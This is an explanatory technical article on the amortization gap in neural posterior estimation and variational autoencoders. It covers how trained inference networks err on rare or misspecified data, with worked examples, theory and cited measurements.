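# The amortization gap and the failures of neural posterior estimators outside their training data

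## Background: posteriors computed by a trained network

Bayesian inference uses data to infer the unknown quantities that produced them. Its result is a posterior, a probability distribution over those quantities given the data. Computing a posterior is often slow and must be repeated for new data. Amortized inference avoids this repetition by training a neural network once. The training is long, but the network can then map any new observation to an approximate posterior in a single pass, often within milliseconds.

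This speed comes with some loss of accuracy. For any one observation, the network's posterior may be less accurate than the best posterior of the same form fitted to that observation alone. Statisticians call this difference the amortization gap. More serious errors can occur when an observation is unlike the training data, or when the training data came from a wrong model of the world. The network still returns a posterior in those cases, and that posterior may be narrow, which indicates high confidence.

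### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A puzzle that Gershman and Goodman (2014) gave people in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* illustrates the parts of the calculation. An enemy is trying to bribe an army's officers. The general defects with probability 0.5. Any other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects, and 0.3 if his superior stays loyal. The 0.5 is the prior, the probability of each hypothesis about the general before any news arrives. The 0.7 and 0.3 give the likelihood, which is how probable the news would be under each hypothesis.

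Suppose both of the general's direct subordinates have defected. If the general defected too, this had a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If he stayed loyal, it had a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Bayes' rule weights each figure by its prior and divides by the total:

0.5 × 0.49 / (0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09) ≈ 0.84

So the posterior probability that the general defected is 0.84. If one subordinate defected and the other stayed loyal, the evidence cancels and the probability is 0.5. If both stayed loyal, it is 0.16. For unknown parameters θ and data x, the general rule is p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x).

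The denominator, p(x), is usually the hard part to compute. It adds up the probability of the data over every hypothesis, and in this example there were only two. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) explains that when the unknown can take K separate values, a computer can still sum over all of them if K is not too large. When the unknown is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which nobody can calculate exactly for most models.

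In much of science, the likelihood is also unavailable. Researchers instead have a simulator, a program that takes parameters and produces artificial data with some randomness. Running it once is easy, but calculating the probability of a particular output requires summing over every sequence of random events that could have led to it, and a realistic simulator may involve thousands of such events. Simulation-based inference refers to methods that only run the simulator and never evaluate its likelihood.

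### From case-by-case computation to a trained network

The older methods work on each observation separately. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves through the parameter space so that the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. Its rule for moving only compares one parameter value with another, so the denominator in Bayes' rule cancels. A chain that has run long enough gives samples from the exact posterior under the assumed model, so researchers often use MCMC as the reference for judging a network. This exact posterior, also called the nominal posterior, is what Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model, whether or not that model is true.

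Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, expressed in nats, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The search is usually faster than MCMC, but its answer can be no better than the best member of the family.

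Both methods start from scratch with every new dataset, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out, and that rules them out for some users. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, give the example of a NASA satellite that measures about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own estimate of carbon dioxide. In accounting, to amortize an initial cost is to write it off over time. Amortized inference similarly spreads the initial computation of training over many later estimates. In the parameter-estimation work the paper reviews, training took between a few minutes and a few hours, and estimates after that were typically at least a hundred times faster than with the classical methods.

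For the officer puzzle, amortized inference could mean computing three answers once (0.16, 0.5 and 0.84) and storing them in a table to look up later. A network replaces the table when there are too many possible observations to list, so it also has to give answers for observations between and beyond its training examples.

*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used the term shortly before the puzzle appeared, for algorithms that do more computation at the start so that they can answer later questions quickly. Gershman and Goodman then proposed it as an account of human thought. They noted that standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work, and they doubted that the brain is so wasteful. In their experiment, 146 people answered questions about the officers, including an easy question whose answer was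 a step towards a harder one. Answers to the two questions were correlated when the easy one came first (0.28), but not significantly when it came second (−0.11). The effect is modest, but it shows that when people reuse a stored answer, a mistake in it carries over in a predictable direction to whatever they build on it.

### Two families of network

At about the same time, *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the neural version of the idea, the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which two networks are trained together. The decoder models how data arise by turning a short hidden vector, the code, into a distribution over data such as images. The encoder takes an image and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over the codes that could have produced it. That Gaussian is the approximate posterior, and a single pass through the encoder replaces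 a separate MCMC run for each image.

The encoder and decoder of a VAE train on real data by raising the ELBO, a lower bound on the log probability that the model gives to those data. The ELBO falls short of the true value by the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the posterior. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) defines the amortization gap as the part of this shortfall that arises because the encoder cannot produce every Gaussian in the family. The decoder changes during training, so the posterior that the encoder should match changes too, and the codes have no outside meaning to check them against.

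Neural posterior estimation (NPE) starts from a simulator that a scientist wrote, with interpretable parameters. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain it with a simulated ball-throw in which the angle is unknown. The simulator takes an angle, adds a random tailwind and measurement error, and returns the distance. They draw 1,000 angles from a prior that covers 0 to 90 degrees, run the simulator on each, and train a network on the pairs of angles and distances to turn a distance into a distribution over angles. For a distance of 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks because a low throw and a high throw can both land there.

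The simulated distances follow the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of data produced by drawing parameters from the prior and running the simulator. The network trains only on data from this distribution and is applied to real observations only after training has finished.

When the data are larger than a single number, an NPE system usually has two parts. A summary network compresses the raw data, such as a long time series or a set of measurements of varying size, into a short, fixed-length vector. A density estimator then turns that vector into a posterior. The simplest density estimators output the mean and variance of a Gaussian, but more often the estimator is a normalizing flow, a network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one through a series of reversible steps. The two parts are generally trained together, so the system learns which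 features of the data to keep.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which are closely related to NPE, in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). A PFN is a transformer trained on many synthetic datasets to predict a hidden label from the rest of the dataset. Once trained, it needs only a single forward pass to make predictions for a new dataset. The leading examples are TabPFN and TabICL, which *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) places at the current frontier of prediction from tabular data.

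The most common check on an NPE network is its coverage, which is how often its credible regions contain the true parameter values. Researchers can measure this by running the network on several hundred simulated datasets, whose true parameters are known. The 90% regions should contain the truth about 90% of the time. If they contain it only 70% of the time, the network is overconfident. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) stress in *BayesFlow 2* that passing a check does not certify the posterior, although failing one reveals a fault. For example, a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass. Coverage is also an average over data from the simulator, so it does not measure how well the network performs on any other data.

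### Wrong models and rare observations

A model is misspecified when it doesn't match the process that produced the real data. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) distinguish three sources of misspecification in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* and introduce each into a simple test where a network estimates the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian from 100 points.

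The prior is misspecified when the real parameters come from a different distribution than the training parameters. In the Gaussian test, the true means cluster around a different centre or spread more widely. In the ball-throw example, someone throws the ball backwards, at an angle the prior excludes. *Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models* (2023) simulates its training data from a prior that describes a healthy population, although doctors would mostly want to use such a tool on sick patients.

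A misspecified simulator gets the link from parameters to data wrong. For example, the Gaussian points may scatter more around their mean than the program assumes, or a gust may carry the ball further than the program's weak tailwind could. Misspecified noise is contamination that the model leaves out. Schmitt and colleagues replace a fraction of the points with draws from an unrelated distribution. In the ball-throw example, the equivalent would be an assistant who sometimes writes down the wrong distance.

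The first of these would not count as misspecification in traditional statistics, where a model is usually considered well specified if some value of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data, regardless of the prior. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a conflict between prior and data as a separate problem in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. The prior matters more for a network because it determines which examples the network trains on, and Schmitt and colleagues widen the definition to cover the whole prior predictive distribution.

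A wrong model can cause two kinds of error. The first affects even exact Bayesian inference. Kelly and colleagues explain that, as data accumulate, the nominal posterior concentrates on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence, and that value may be of little use. It is still well defined, and an MCMC run that converges will find it. The second kind occurs when an amortized network departs from the nominal posterior. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that the network's output may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. To identify the network's own error, one has to compare its output with the nominal posterior, because a comparison with the truth mixes the two kinds of error.

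*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) gives an example of the first kind alone. An instrument measures a quantity θ with some random error, and its simulator adds a constant offset λ that the real instrument lacks. The real data resemble the simulated data used to train the network, and the network may reproduce the nominal posterior without error, but the estimate of θ is still too low by λ. By the usual definition, this model counts as well specified because the parameter value θ − λ reproduces the data exactly.

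Conversely, an observation can be very unusual even when the model is correct. A throw at the best possible angle with the strongest tailwind the program allows will land further than nearly all the training throws. The nominal posterior is then right in every sense, but the network has had few examples to learn it from, and Schmitt and colleagues expect the network to be less accurate when there are few simulations. "Off-distribution input" means any observation that the training distribution produces rarely or never, so it covers this case as well as the backward throw and the gust.

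### Three possible kinds of error

According to Deistler and colleagues, a network given an impossible distance can "behave erratically", and it returns neither the posterior for the nearest possible distance nor a very broad posterior. Kühmichel and colleagues write that the output may come to reflect the training distribution and the network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. Their description leaves room for some regularity, whereas the first suggests noise.

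The officer puzzle can illustrate the possibilities. Suppose several networks trained only on generals with exactly two subordinates and learned the three correct answers. Each network now gets a general with ten subordinates, eight of whom have defected. There are six more defectors than loyal officers, and each extra defector multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the exact posterior is 0.994.

The errors are unsystematic if nothing predicts their direction. One network returns 0.6, a second with different random starting weights returns 0.99, and a third returns 0.2. An error on this general does not help predict the error on the next.

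Errors are patterned if their direction is predictable, either across inputs or across separately trained networks. For example, every network might give an answer too close to 0.5 whenever a general has many subordinates. That could happen for many reasons, including mundane ones, such as the networks' outputs rarely reaching extreme values.

An internal criterion is a single way of scoring hypotheses that the network in effect applies to every input. Suppose a network uses the share of subordinates who defected, when it should use the difference between the numbers of defectors and loyalists. If every training case has two subordinates, both rules give the same answers, so training doesn't favor the correct one. With eight defectors out of ten, the share rule gives about 0.71 if it draws a straight line between the answers it learned, which is far too cautious. With a single subordinate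 who defects, it gives 0.84 when the correct answer is 0.7, which is too confident. Someone who knew the rule could have predicted both errors, even though they are in opposite directions. Such a criterion is said to drift, because it matches the posterior on the training distribution but departs from it elsewhere.

A safety argument about systems that are reliable only under familiar conditions depends on which of the three describes the errors of real networks.

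## Theory: what training fixes and what it leaves free

The loss function of an NPE network shows which errors training penalizes and how heavily.

### The loss averages over simulated data

Write q(θ | x) for the probability density that the network gives to the parameter θ when its input is the data x. Training adjusts the network to make −log q(θ | x) as small as possible on average:

L = E[−log q(θ | x)], where θ ~ p(θ) and x ~ p(x | θ)

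Here E is the average over simulated pairs. Minimizing the loss leads to the posterior p(θ | x), even though the posterior does not appear in the formula.

The joint distribution of the training pairs (θ, x) factors in two ways, p(θ) p(x | θ) = p(x) p(θ | x). Drawing θ from the prior and then simulating x therefore gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing x from the prior predictive distribution and then θ from the posterior for that x. Each simulated θ is thus one sample from the exact posterior for its x. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that one sample per dataset is enough because the network interpolates between many similar datasets.

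Next, for a fixed x, add and subtract log p(θ | x):

−log q(θ | x) = log [p(θ | x) / q(θ | x)] − log p(θ | x)

Averaged over the posterior, the first term on the right is the KL divergence from the nominal posterior to the network's output. The second is the entropy of the posterior, H(x), which depends on how spread out it is. Averaging over x as well gives

L = E[KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x))] + E[H(x)], where x ~ p(x)

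The network does not affect the entropy, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the average KL divergence. The average is over the prior predictive distribution p(x), so it weights each possible observation by how often the simulator produces it.

Papamakarios and Murray (2016) proved in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* that the loss is at its minimum only if the network's output equals the posterior for all data except a set that the simulator produces with probability zero. The theorem assumes unlimited simulations and a sufficiently flexible network. If the training parameters come from some other prior, the network learns the posterior for that prior instead.

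The KL divergence in the loss averages over the nominal posterior rather than the network's estimate, so the penalty grows without limit as the network's density approaches zero at parameter values that the posterior allows. In the ball-throw example, a network that left out one of the two peaks at 13 metres would incur a large penalty. The loss therefore discourages overconfidence, but only on data like those in training.

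### What a rare error costs

Suppose θ has the prior N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument measures it once with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The readings x then follow N(0, 2), and the posterior is N(x/2, 1/2). Suppose also that a network returns exactly this posterior for readings between −4 and 4, but its mean never goes above 2 or below −2. For every reading above 4, it returns N(2, 1/2).

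| Reading x | Correct mean | Network's mean | Error in posterior standard deviations | KL divergence in nats | Probability of a reading at least this large in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 4.2 | 9 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

At x = 10, the network's 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4, while the correct one runs from 3.6 to 6.4. The two do not overlap, and the network's interval is no wider than usual, so the error can't be detected from its width.

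This error barely increases the training loss. The lowest possible loss in this problem is 1.0724 nats, and the flat mean adds about 0.0004 nats, of which readings beyond 10 contribute roughly 10⁻¹¹. A million simulations would include about 22 readings beyond 6, but we would need about 650 billion simulations to expect one beyond 10.

In practice an analyst would not notice the 0.0004, because the entropy term is usually unknown, and without it the loss is only useful for comparing networks. The coverage of any interval on simulated data would also change by less than half a percentage point, because fewer than one simulated reading in 200 falls where the network is wrong.

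Real networks can level off in this way. Papamakarios and Murray built theirs from tanh units, whose outputs flatten for large inputs, so the mean that such a network produces must flatten too. But other mistakes would barely raise the loss either. Giving a mean of −20 for all readings above 10, for example, would add less than a billionth of a nat. So the loss does not determine the direction of errors on very rare inputs. If those errors follow a pattern, it must come from the network's architecture, the training procedure, or what the network learned on more common inputs.

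The loss also does not imply that there will be an error. A network whose mean is a straight line in x would be right at x = 10, because the correct mean is also a straight line. The averaged KL divergence shows only that training does not ensure the network's accuracy when real data depart from the prior predictive distribution. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) starts from the same formula and concludes that the quality of NPE deteriorates in that case, which is a reasonable expectation but does not follow from the formula alone.

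In theory, the weights in the average should not matter. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* points out that any weighting that covers all possible data has the same optimum. With limited simulations, however, the weighting determines where the network is accurate, and weighting by p(x) gives little weight to rare events, which are sometimes the most interesting.

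A toy problem in Papamakarios and Murray shows the effect. A network trained on 10,000 simulations from the full prior learned the posterior for a wide range of observations. A second network was trained on 1,000 simulations, after 800 others had been used to find the parameters plausible for one chosen observation. It was accurate only near that observation.

The summary network adds a further source of error. *Two-way Guidance* (2026) separates the average KL divergence into the information that the summary discards and the remaining error of the density estimator. The first term is zero if the summary preserves the posterior for almost every simulated dataset. For example, the share rule in the officer puzzle discards the number of subordinates, which adds no error as long as that number is always two.

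### The value that exact inference converges to

The 9 nats at x = 10 measure how far the network's posterior is from the nominal posterior. The nominal posterior can also be wrong about θ, and the two errors can partly cancel. Suppose a faulty instrument produced the reading of 10 and θ is really 1. The nominal posterior is centred on 5 and the network's on 2, so the network's is closer to the true value even though it approximates the nominal posterior badly.

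The nominal posterior concentrates on the parameter value closest to the truth in KL divergence, which we can see by comparing two values, a and b. After n independent observations, the posterior odds of a against b equal the prior odds times exp(n × r), where r is the average over the data of log p(y | a) − log p(y | b). As n grows, r converges to KL(p* ‖ p_b) − KL(p* ‖ p_a), where p* is the true distribution of the data. If a is closer to the truth in KL divergence, this limit is positive and the odds in favor of a grow exponentially. Statisticians call the minimizer of KL(p* ‖ p_θ) the pseudo-true parameter, which is the true value if the model is correct.

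Suppose we model each reading as θ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The true θ is 0, but a fault adds 10 to one reading in ten. The pseudo-true value for a Gaussian model with fixed variance is the mean of the data, which is 1 here. With a flat prior, the posterior after 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an analyst would be very confident that θ is near 1, and more data would only strengthen that belief.

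Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains why outliers have such influence. The posterior depends on −log p(y | θ), which grows without limit as the model's probability for an observation approaches zero. Jewson also reviews the proof that credible intervals lose their usual coverage. In the example, the faults raise the variance of the readings from 1 to 10, but the posterior's width still reflects a variance of 1, so the 95% intervals from exact inference contain even the pseudo-true value less than half the time.

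Exact inference reaches the pseudo-true value because it evaluates the likelihood of the real data at each parameter value. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), an older simulation-based method, also uses the real data directly. It draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, and keeps the parameters whose simulated summaries are close to the observed ones. Kelly and colleagues report in their review that ABC has its own pseudo-true value, the parameter value whose expected summaries are closest to the observed ones.

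NPE has no comparable step. After training, it passes the real data through a fixed function, and nothing checks whether the resulting parameters could have produced those data. If the data are far from the training distribution, the output depends on how that function happens to extrapolate. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, note that MCMC and the simplest forms of ABC have a convergence guarantee under misspecification that neural methods do not yet have.

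### The conditions under which NPE provably works

Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, proved the first general guarantees for NPE. In their setting, an analyst reduces n real observations to a few summary statistics and gives these to a network that has trained on N simulated datasets. The target is the nominal posterior given the summaries. Their main theorems rest on six assumptions:

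- As n grows, the real summaries settle at a fixed value b₀, with Gaussian fluctuations and few extreme values.
- The simulated summaries have a mean b(θ) for each parameter value, and few extreme values.
- Some parameter value θ₀ makes b(θ₀) equal to b₀, and near θ₀ the model gives the real summaries a density not much lower than their true density. This is the compatibility condition.
- The prior puts enough probability near θ₀.
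- At b₀, the expected KL divergence from the nominal posterior to the network's output goes to zero as N grows.
- Near b₀, both the nominal posterior and the network's output change gradually as the summaries change.

Under these assumptions, the network's posterior concentrates on parameters whose expected summaries match b₀. It concentrates as fast as the exact posterior if the network's error at b₀ shrinks quickly enough. A second theorem shows that if the exact posterior approaches a Gaussian, and the network's error shrinks faster than that Gaussian narrows, the network's posterior approaches the same Gaussian. Its credible regions are then as reliable as those of the exact posterior.

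The compatibility condition requires only that the model can reproduce the summaries, so the model doesn't have to be true. An analyst can sometimes satisfy it by choosing summaries that omit features of the data the simulator gets wrong. But the guarantee is also weak. For example, the instrument whose simulator adds a false offset λ can meet every condition and still give estimates that are wrong by λ.

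The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the network is accurate at b₀. Frazier and colleagues bound the distance between the network's output and the exact posterior by adding three amounts: how much the network's output changes between b₀ and the observed summaries, how much the exact posterior changes between them, and how far apart the two are at b₀. The first two are small because the changes are gradual, and the third is small by assumption. So the theorem shows what follows if training makes a network accurate at the real data, but not that training does so. *AIM* (2026) later proves a consistency theorem for a different class of models, again assuming that the KL divergence vanishes at the observed summaries.

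The number of simulations this takes depends on the number of parameters, the number of summaries and the smoothness of the posterior. For 1,000 observations, five parameters and ten summaries, Frazier and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 178,000 simulations under one smoothness assumption, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Their calculation assumes the network learns at the best possible rate for posteriors of that smoothness, but they know of no proof that the usual networks do.

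Their experiments on data from the model itself show that too few simulations can make the same kind of network underconfident about one parameter and overconfident about another. In a model of the particles that weaken steel, with 1,000 observations and only 1,000 simulations, 80% intervals for the rate of particles contained the truth 97% of the time, so they were too wide. With a million simulations, they contained it 80% of the time. But for a parameter that controls the shape of the size distribution, with 100 observations and 100 simulations, the 80% intervals contained the truth only 26% of the time.

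More simulations did not always close the gap to the exact posterior. For a flexible four-parameter distribution with 5,000 observations, the estimated KL divergence fell from 4.8 nats with 5,000 simulations to 1.8 with about 350,000, but was still 1.8 with 25 million. Something else, perhaps the network or its training, seems to limit accuracy at that point.

### When the model cannot produce the data

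Summaries are incompatible when no parameter value can reproduce them. Formally, the smallest distance between b₀ and b(θ), over all values of θ, is greater than zero. In the Gaussian example, a reading of 10 is rare but possible, so enough simulations would include readings like it. As n grows, simulations cannot reproduce incompatible summaries, however many an analyst runs.

If the model gives the data zero density at every parameter value, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so there is no nominal posterior for the network to approximate. More often, the model gives the data a tiny but positive density, and the nominal posterior is still well defined.

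Frazier and colleagues tested a case of this kind with a moving average model, in which each value of a time series is a random shock plus fractions θ₁ and θ₂ of the two shocks before it. The variance of such a series is 1 + θ₁² + θ₂², which cannot be less than 1. They set the observed variance to 0.99 for a slight conflict and to 0.01 for an extreme one, then compared the network's posterior with the exact posterior given the summaries. More simulations reduced the KL divergence between the two at a variance of 0.99 but not at 0.01. Because the reference was the exact posterior under the model, the remaining error came from the network, not the model.

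Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, include the distinction between rare and impossible data in their definition of the amortization gap. They define the gap for a given observation as the network's loss on that observation minus the lowest loss that any setting of its weights could achieve on it. In the Gaussian example, the network can represent the correct posterior exactly, so the approximation gap is zero and the amortization gap accounts for all 9 nats.

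They then divide the gap into estimation error, which depends on how the training data are distributed around the observation, and extrapolation error, which arises when the observation lies outside what the simulator can produce. They derive an upper bound on the estimation error that grows with the average distance between the training summaries and the observed ones. Giving more weight to simulations close to the observation can therefore reduce the bound, and it does not change the correct answer as long as the weights depend only on the summaries.

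The bound also shows how a very broad prior can hurt accuracy on an ordinary observation, since extreme simulations may dominate the loss and use up the network's capacity. The bound is uninformative for incompatible data because this theory puts no upper limit on the extrapolation error. Reweighting cannot help when there are no simulations near the observation.

The network may still work without a guarantee. The review by Kelly and colleagues applies four methods to a simpler moving average model with a single parameter θ between −1 and 1. The real data come from a quite different process, with a variance near 0.0007 and no correlation between successive values. The model again cannot produce a variance below 1. It matches the data most closely at θ = 0, which is also the sensible answer because it implies no correlation.

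The ABC posterior concentrated near 0, as its theory predicts. Bayesian synthetic likelihood, which treats the summaries as Gaussian and scales the mismatch by their covariance, gave a posterior with several peaks away from 0. Neural likelihood estimation, which trains a network to approximate the likelihood and then runs MCMC, gave a posterior at the edge of the allowed range. NPE performed well, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. Kelly and colleagues caution that it is hard to predict how either neural method will behave on a misspecified model.

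## Measured gaps between amortized and per-instance variational inference

We cannot determine the size of a trained network's errors from the loss function. Researchers first measured these errors in variational autoencoders, where they could search for the best Gaussian over one image's codes and compare it with the Gaussian that the encoder produces in a single pass.

### Splitting the shortfall in two

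Write z for the code and q(z) for any approximate posterior over it. Since p(x, z) = p(x) p(z | x), log p(x) equals log p(x, z) − log p(z | x) for every z. Averaging over q, then adding and subtracting log q(z), gives

log p(x) = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)), where z ~ q(z)

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), written L[q]. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO by one nat lowers the KL divergence by one nat. An optimizer can therefore move q towards the posterior without computing it.

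Now let q be the encoder's output for one image, and let q* be the member of the same family with the highest ELBO for that image. Then

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The left side is the inference gap. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains even for the best member of the family, and the second is the amortization gap.

Suppose the posterior over a code of two numbers is a Gaussian in which each number has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, but the family contains only uncorrelated Gaussians. The best of these is too narrow, with a variance of 0.36 for each number, and the approximation gap is 0.51 nats. If the encoder outputs those variances but misplaces one mean by 0.6, the amortization gap is another 0.5 nats.

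A small gap in a VAE does not rule out overconfidence, because the ELBO's KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the NPE loss. It averages over q, so it is large when q puts probability where the posterior has little, but modest when q leaves out part of the posterior. If a posterior has two equal and well-separated peaks, a q that matches one of them exactly has a gap of only 0.69 nats. In the NPE loss, the penalty for the same omission has no upper limit, so the size of a VAE's gap is not comparable with a divergence measured for an NPE network.

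*From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* distinguishes a third part, the optimization gap, which arises when the encoder could represent a better answer than its training has reached. Most measurements include this in the amortization gap.

### The first measurements

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, estimated three quantities for each image, including L[q] and L[q*]. They computed L[q] directly from the encoder's output. For L[q*], they started from a standard Gaussian instead and adjusted its parameters with Adam. They checked the average ELBO every 100 steps and stopped after ten checks in a row without improvement.

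The third quantity, log p(x), is the hardest to estimate. They computed it mainly by annealed importance sampling, which draws codes from the prior and moves them through 10,000 intermediate distributions that change gradually into the posterior. The weights collected along the way give a lower bound on log p(x). To check this bound, they simulated images from the model, for which exact posterior samples are available, and ran the procedure backwards from those samples to get an upper bound. The two bounds agreed to within 0.1 nats for the two simpler datasets and 1 nat for the third.

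The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 photographs with each color channel reduced to on or off. The table gives gaps in nats, averaged over 1,000 training images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. "Flow" stands for a more flexible family built from a normalizing flow and an auxiliary variable.

| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap |
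|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | Flow | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flow | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Flow | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 |

With the Gaussian family, amortization accounts for about half of the inference gap on MNIST and almost three quarters on CIFAR. If the amortization gap came entirely from misplaced means and were spread evenly across the 50 latent dimensions, each mean would be off by about 0.2 posterior standard deviations on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR. The true amortization gaps may be somewhat larger, since Adam may not have reached the best Gaussian.

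The approximation gaps are small partly because the decoder adapts to the variational family used in training. On MNIST, the best Gaussian for each image was only 0.4 nats worse than the best flow when the model was trained with Gaussians, but 23 nats worse when it was trained with flows. Decoders with more layers also had smaller approximation gaps. The simulator in NPE is fixed, so these figures may understate the approximation gap of a Gaussian there.

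To study the encoder alone, Cremer and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST and froze its decoder, which fixed the true posterior for each image. They then replaced the encoder with newly trained ones that had no hidden layers and could only compute linear functions of the pixels. With a Gaussian output, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap only 1.91. Adding a flow reduced the amortization gap to 12.86. Researchers usually add a flow to reduce the approximation gap, but here its extra parameters also compensated for the linear encoder's limitations. Reported gains from richer variational families may therefore come more from better amortization than from the richer shapes those families allow.

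At least on training images, widening the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units also reduced the Gaussian amortization gap, from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

Cremer and colleagues also tracked both gaps on held-out images while training on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images. The approximation gap was about the same for training and validation images, but in every model the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. A model with a larger encoder and a model with a flow ended with similar estimates of log p(x) on validation images, but the model with the larger encoder had a clearly lower ELBO. So the extra encoder capacity had improved inference more for training images than for new ones.

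### Smoother encoders

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, concluded that an encoder can be too expressive. In their MNIST models, a larger encoder raised the inference gap on test images from 8.54 to 11.32 nats. They then added random noise to the encoder's input during training, which forces it to give similar answers for similar images. The test gap fell to 6.34 nats on MNIST, and from 28.90 to 23.40 on a dataset of silhouettes, but it went from 12.03 to 12.56 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. The decoder trained alongside each encoder, so part of the improvement may come from posteriors that were easier to approximate.

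They also derived what a perfectly flexible encoder would learn from noisy inputs, assuming that every posterior belongs to the chosen family. For any input, it would output a weighted average of the natural parameters of the training images' posteriors, with more weight on images closer to the input. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, these parameters include the precision, which is one divided by the variance.

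This encoder's precision therefore can never fall below the lowest precision among the training posteriors, however strange the image. The encoder will be overconfident on any image whose correct posterior is wider than all of the training posteriors. Real encoders may not follow the formula far from their training data, because training puts almost no weight on inputs that the noise rarely produces.

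### Refining the network's answer

As Kim and colleagues explain, another way to reduce the amortization gap is to start from the encoder's output and optimize further for each observation. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, describe three versions. In the first, gradient steps refine the encoder's output and the decoder trains on the refined posterior, while the encoder still trains on its own ELBO. The second, called semi-amortized inference, also passes gradients back through the refinement steps, so the encoder learns to give good starting points. In the third, a network learns to make the refinement steps.

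Their own method builds on the first version and also uses the intermediate distributions from refinement. They tested it on photographs of house numbers, where a standard VAE reached a test log-likelihood of −2,202.90 nats per image. Training with ten refinement steps raised this to −2,074.43, and their method raised it to −2,059.62. On Omniglot, refinement made little difference after the first phase of training.

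The 128-nat improvement from refinement comes from a better decoder, so it does not measure the amortization gap. In the standard VAE, even after 500 refinement steps, the approximate posterior differed from the prior by only 0.40 nats, compared with 45.28 in the VAE trained with refinement. The standard decoder had learned to generate images almost without using the latent code. An encoder can easily produce a posterior nearly equal to the prior, so the gap can also be small because there is little to infer.

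Refinement gives up some of the speed of amortization. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) avoids this by training a second network to adjust the encoder for each input. The method reduced the amortization gap on synthetic and real data without optimizing separately for each input.

### When the gap can close

Margossian and Blei (*Amortized Variational Inference*, 2023) asked whether a sufficiently flexible network could remove the gap entirely. They considered datasets in which each observation has its own hidden variable and all observations share some global parameters. Per-instance inference fits a separate distribution to each hidden variable. An amortized network must produce all these distributions with a single function of the observation, so equal observations always get the same distribution. The gap can close entirely only if some function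 maps each observation to its best distribution.

They proved that, in general, such a function exists only for what they call simple hierarchical models, where each observation depends only on its own hidden variable and the shared parameters. VAEs belong to this class. In a linear example, which we can read as pupils' scores on one test, the best estimate of a pupil's ability is a fixed multiple of the difference between their score and the class average, and the variance is the same for everyone. Three numbers (a slope, an intercept and a variance) are therefore enough for any number of pupils. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, the amortized fit matched the per-instance one.

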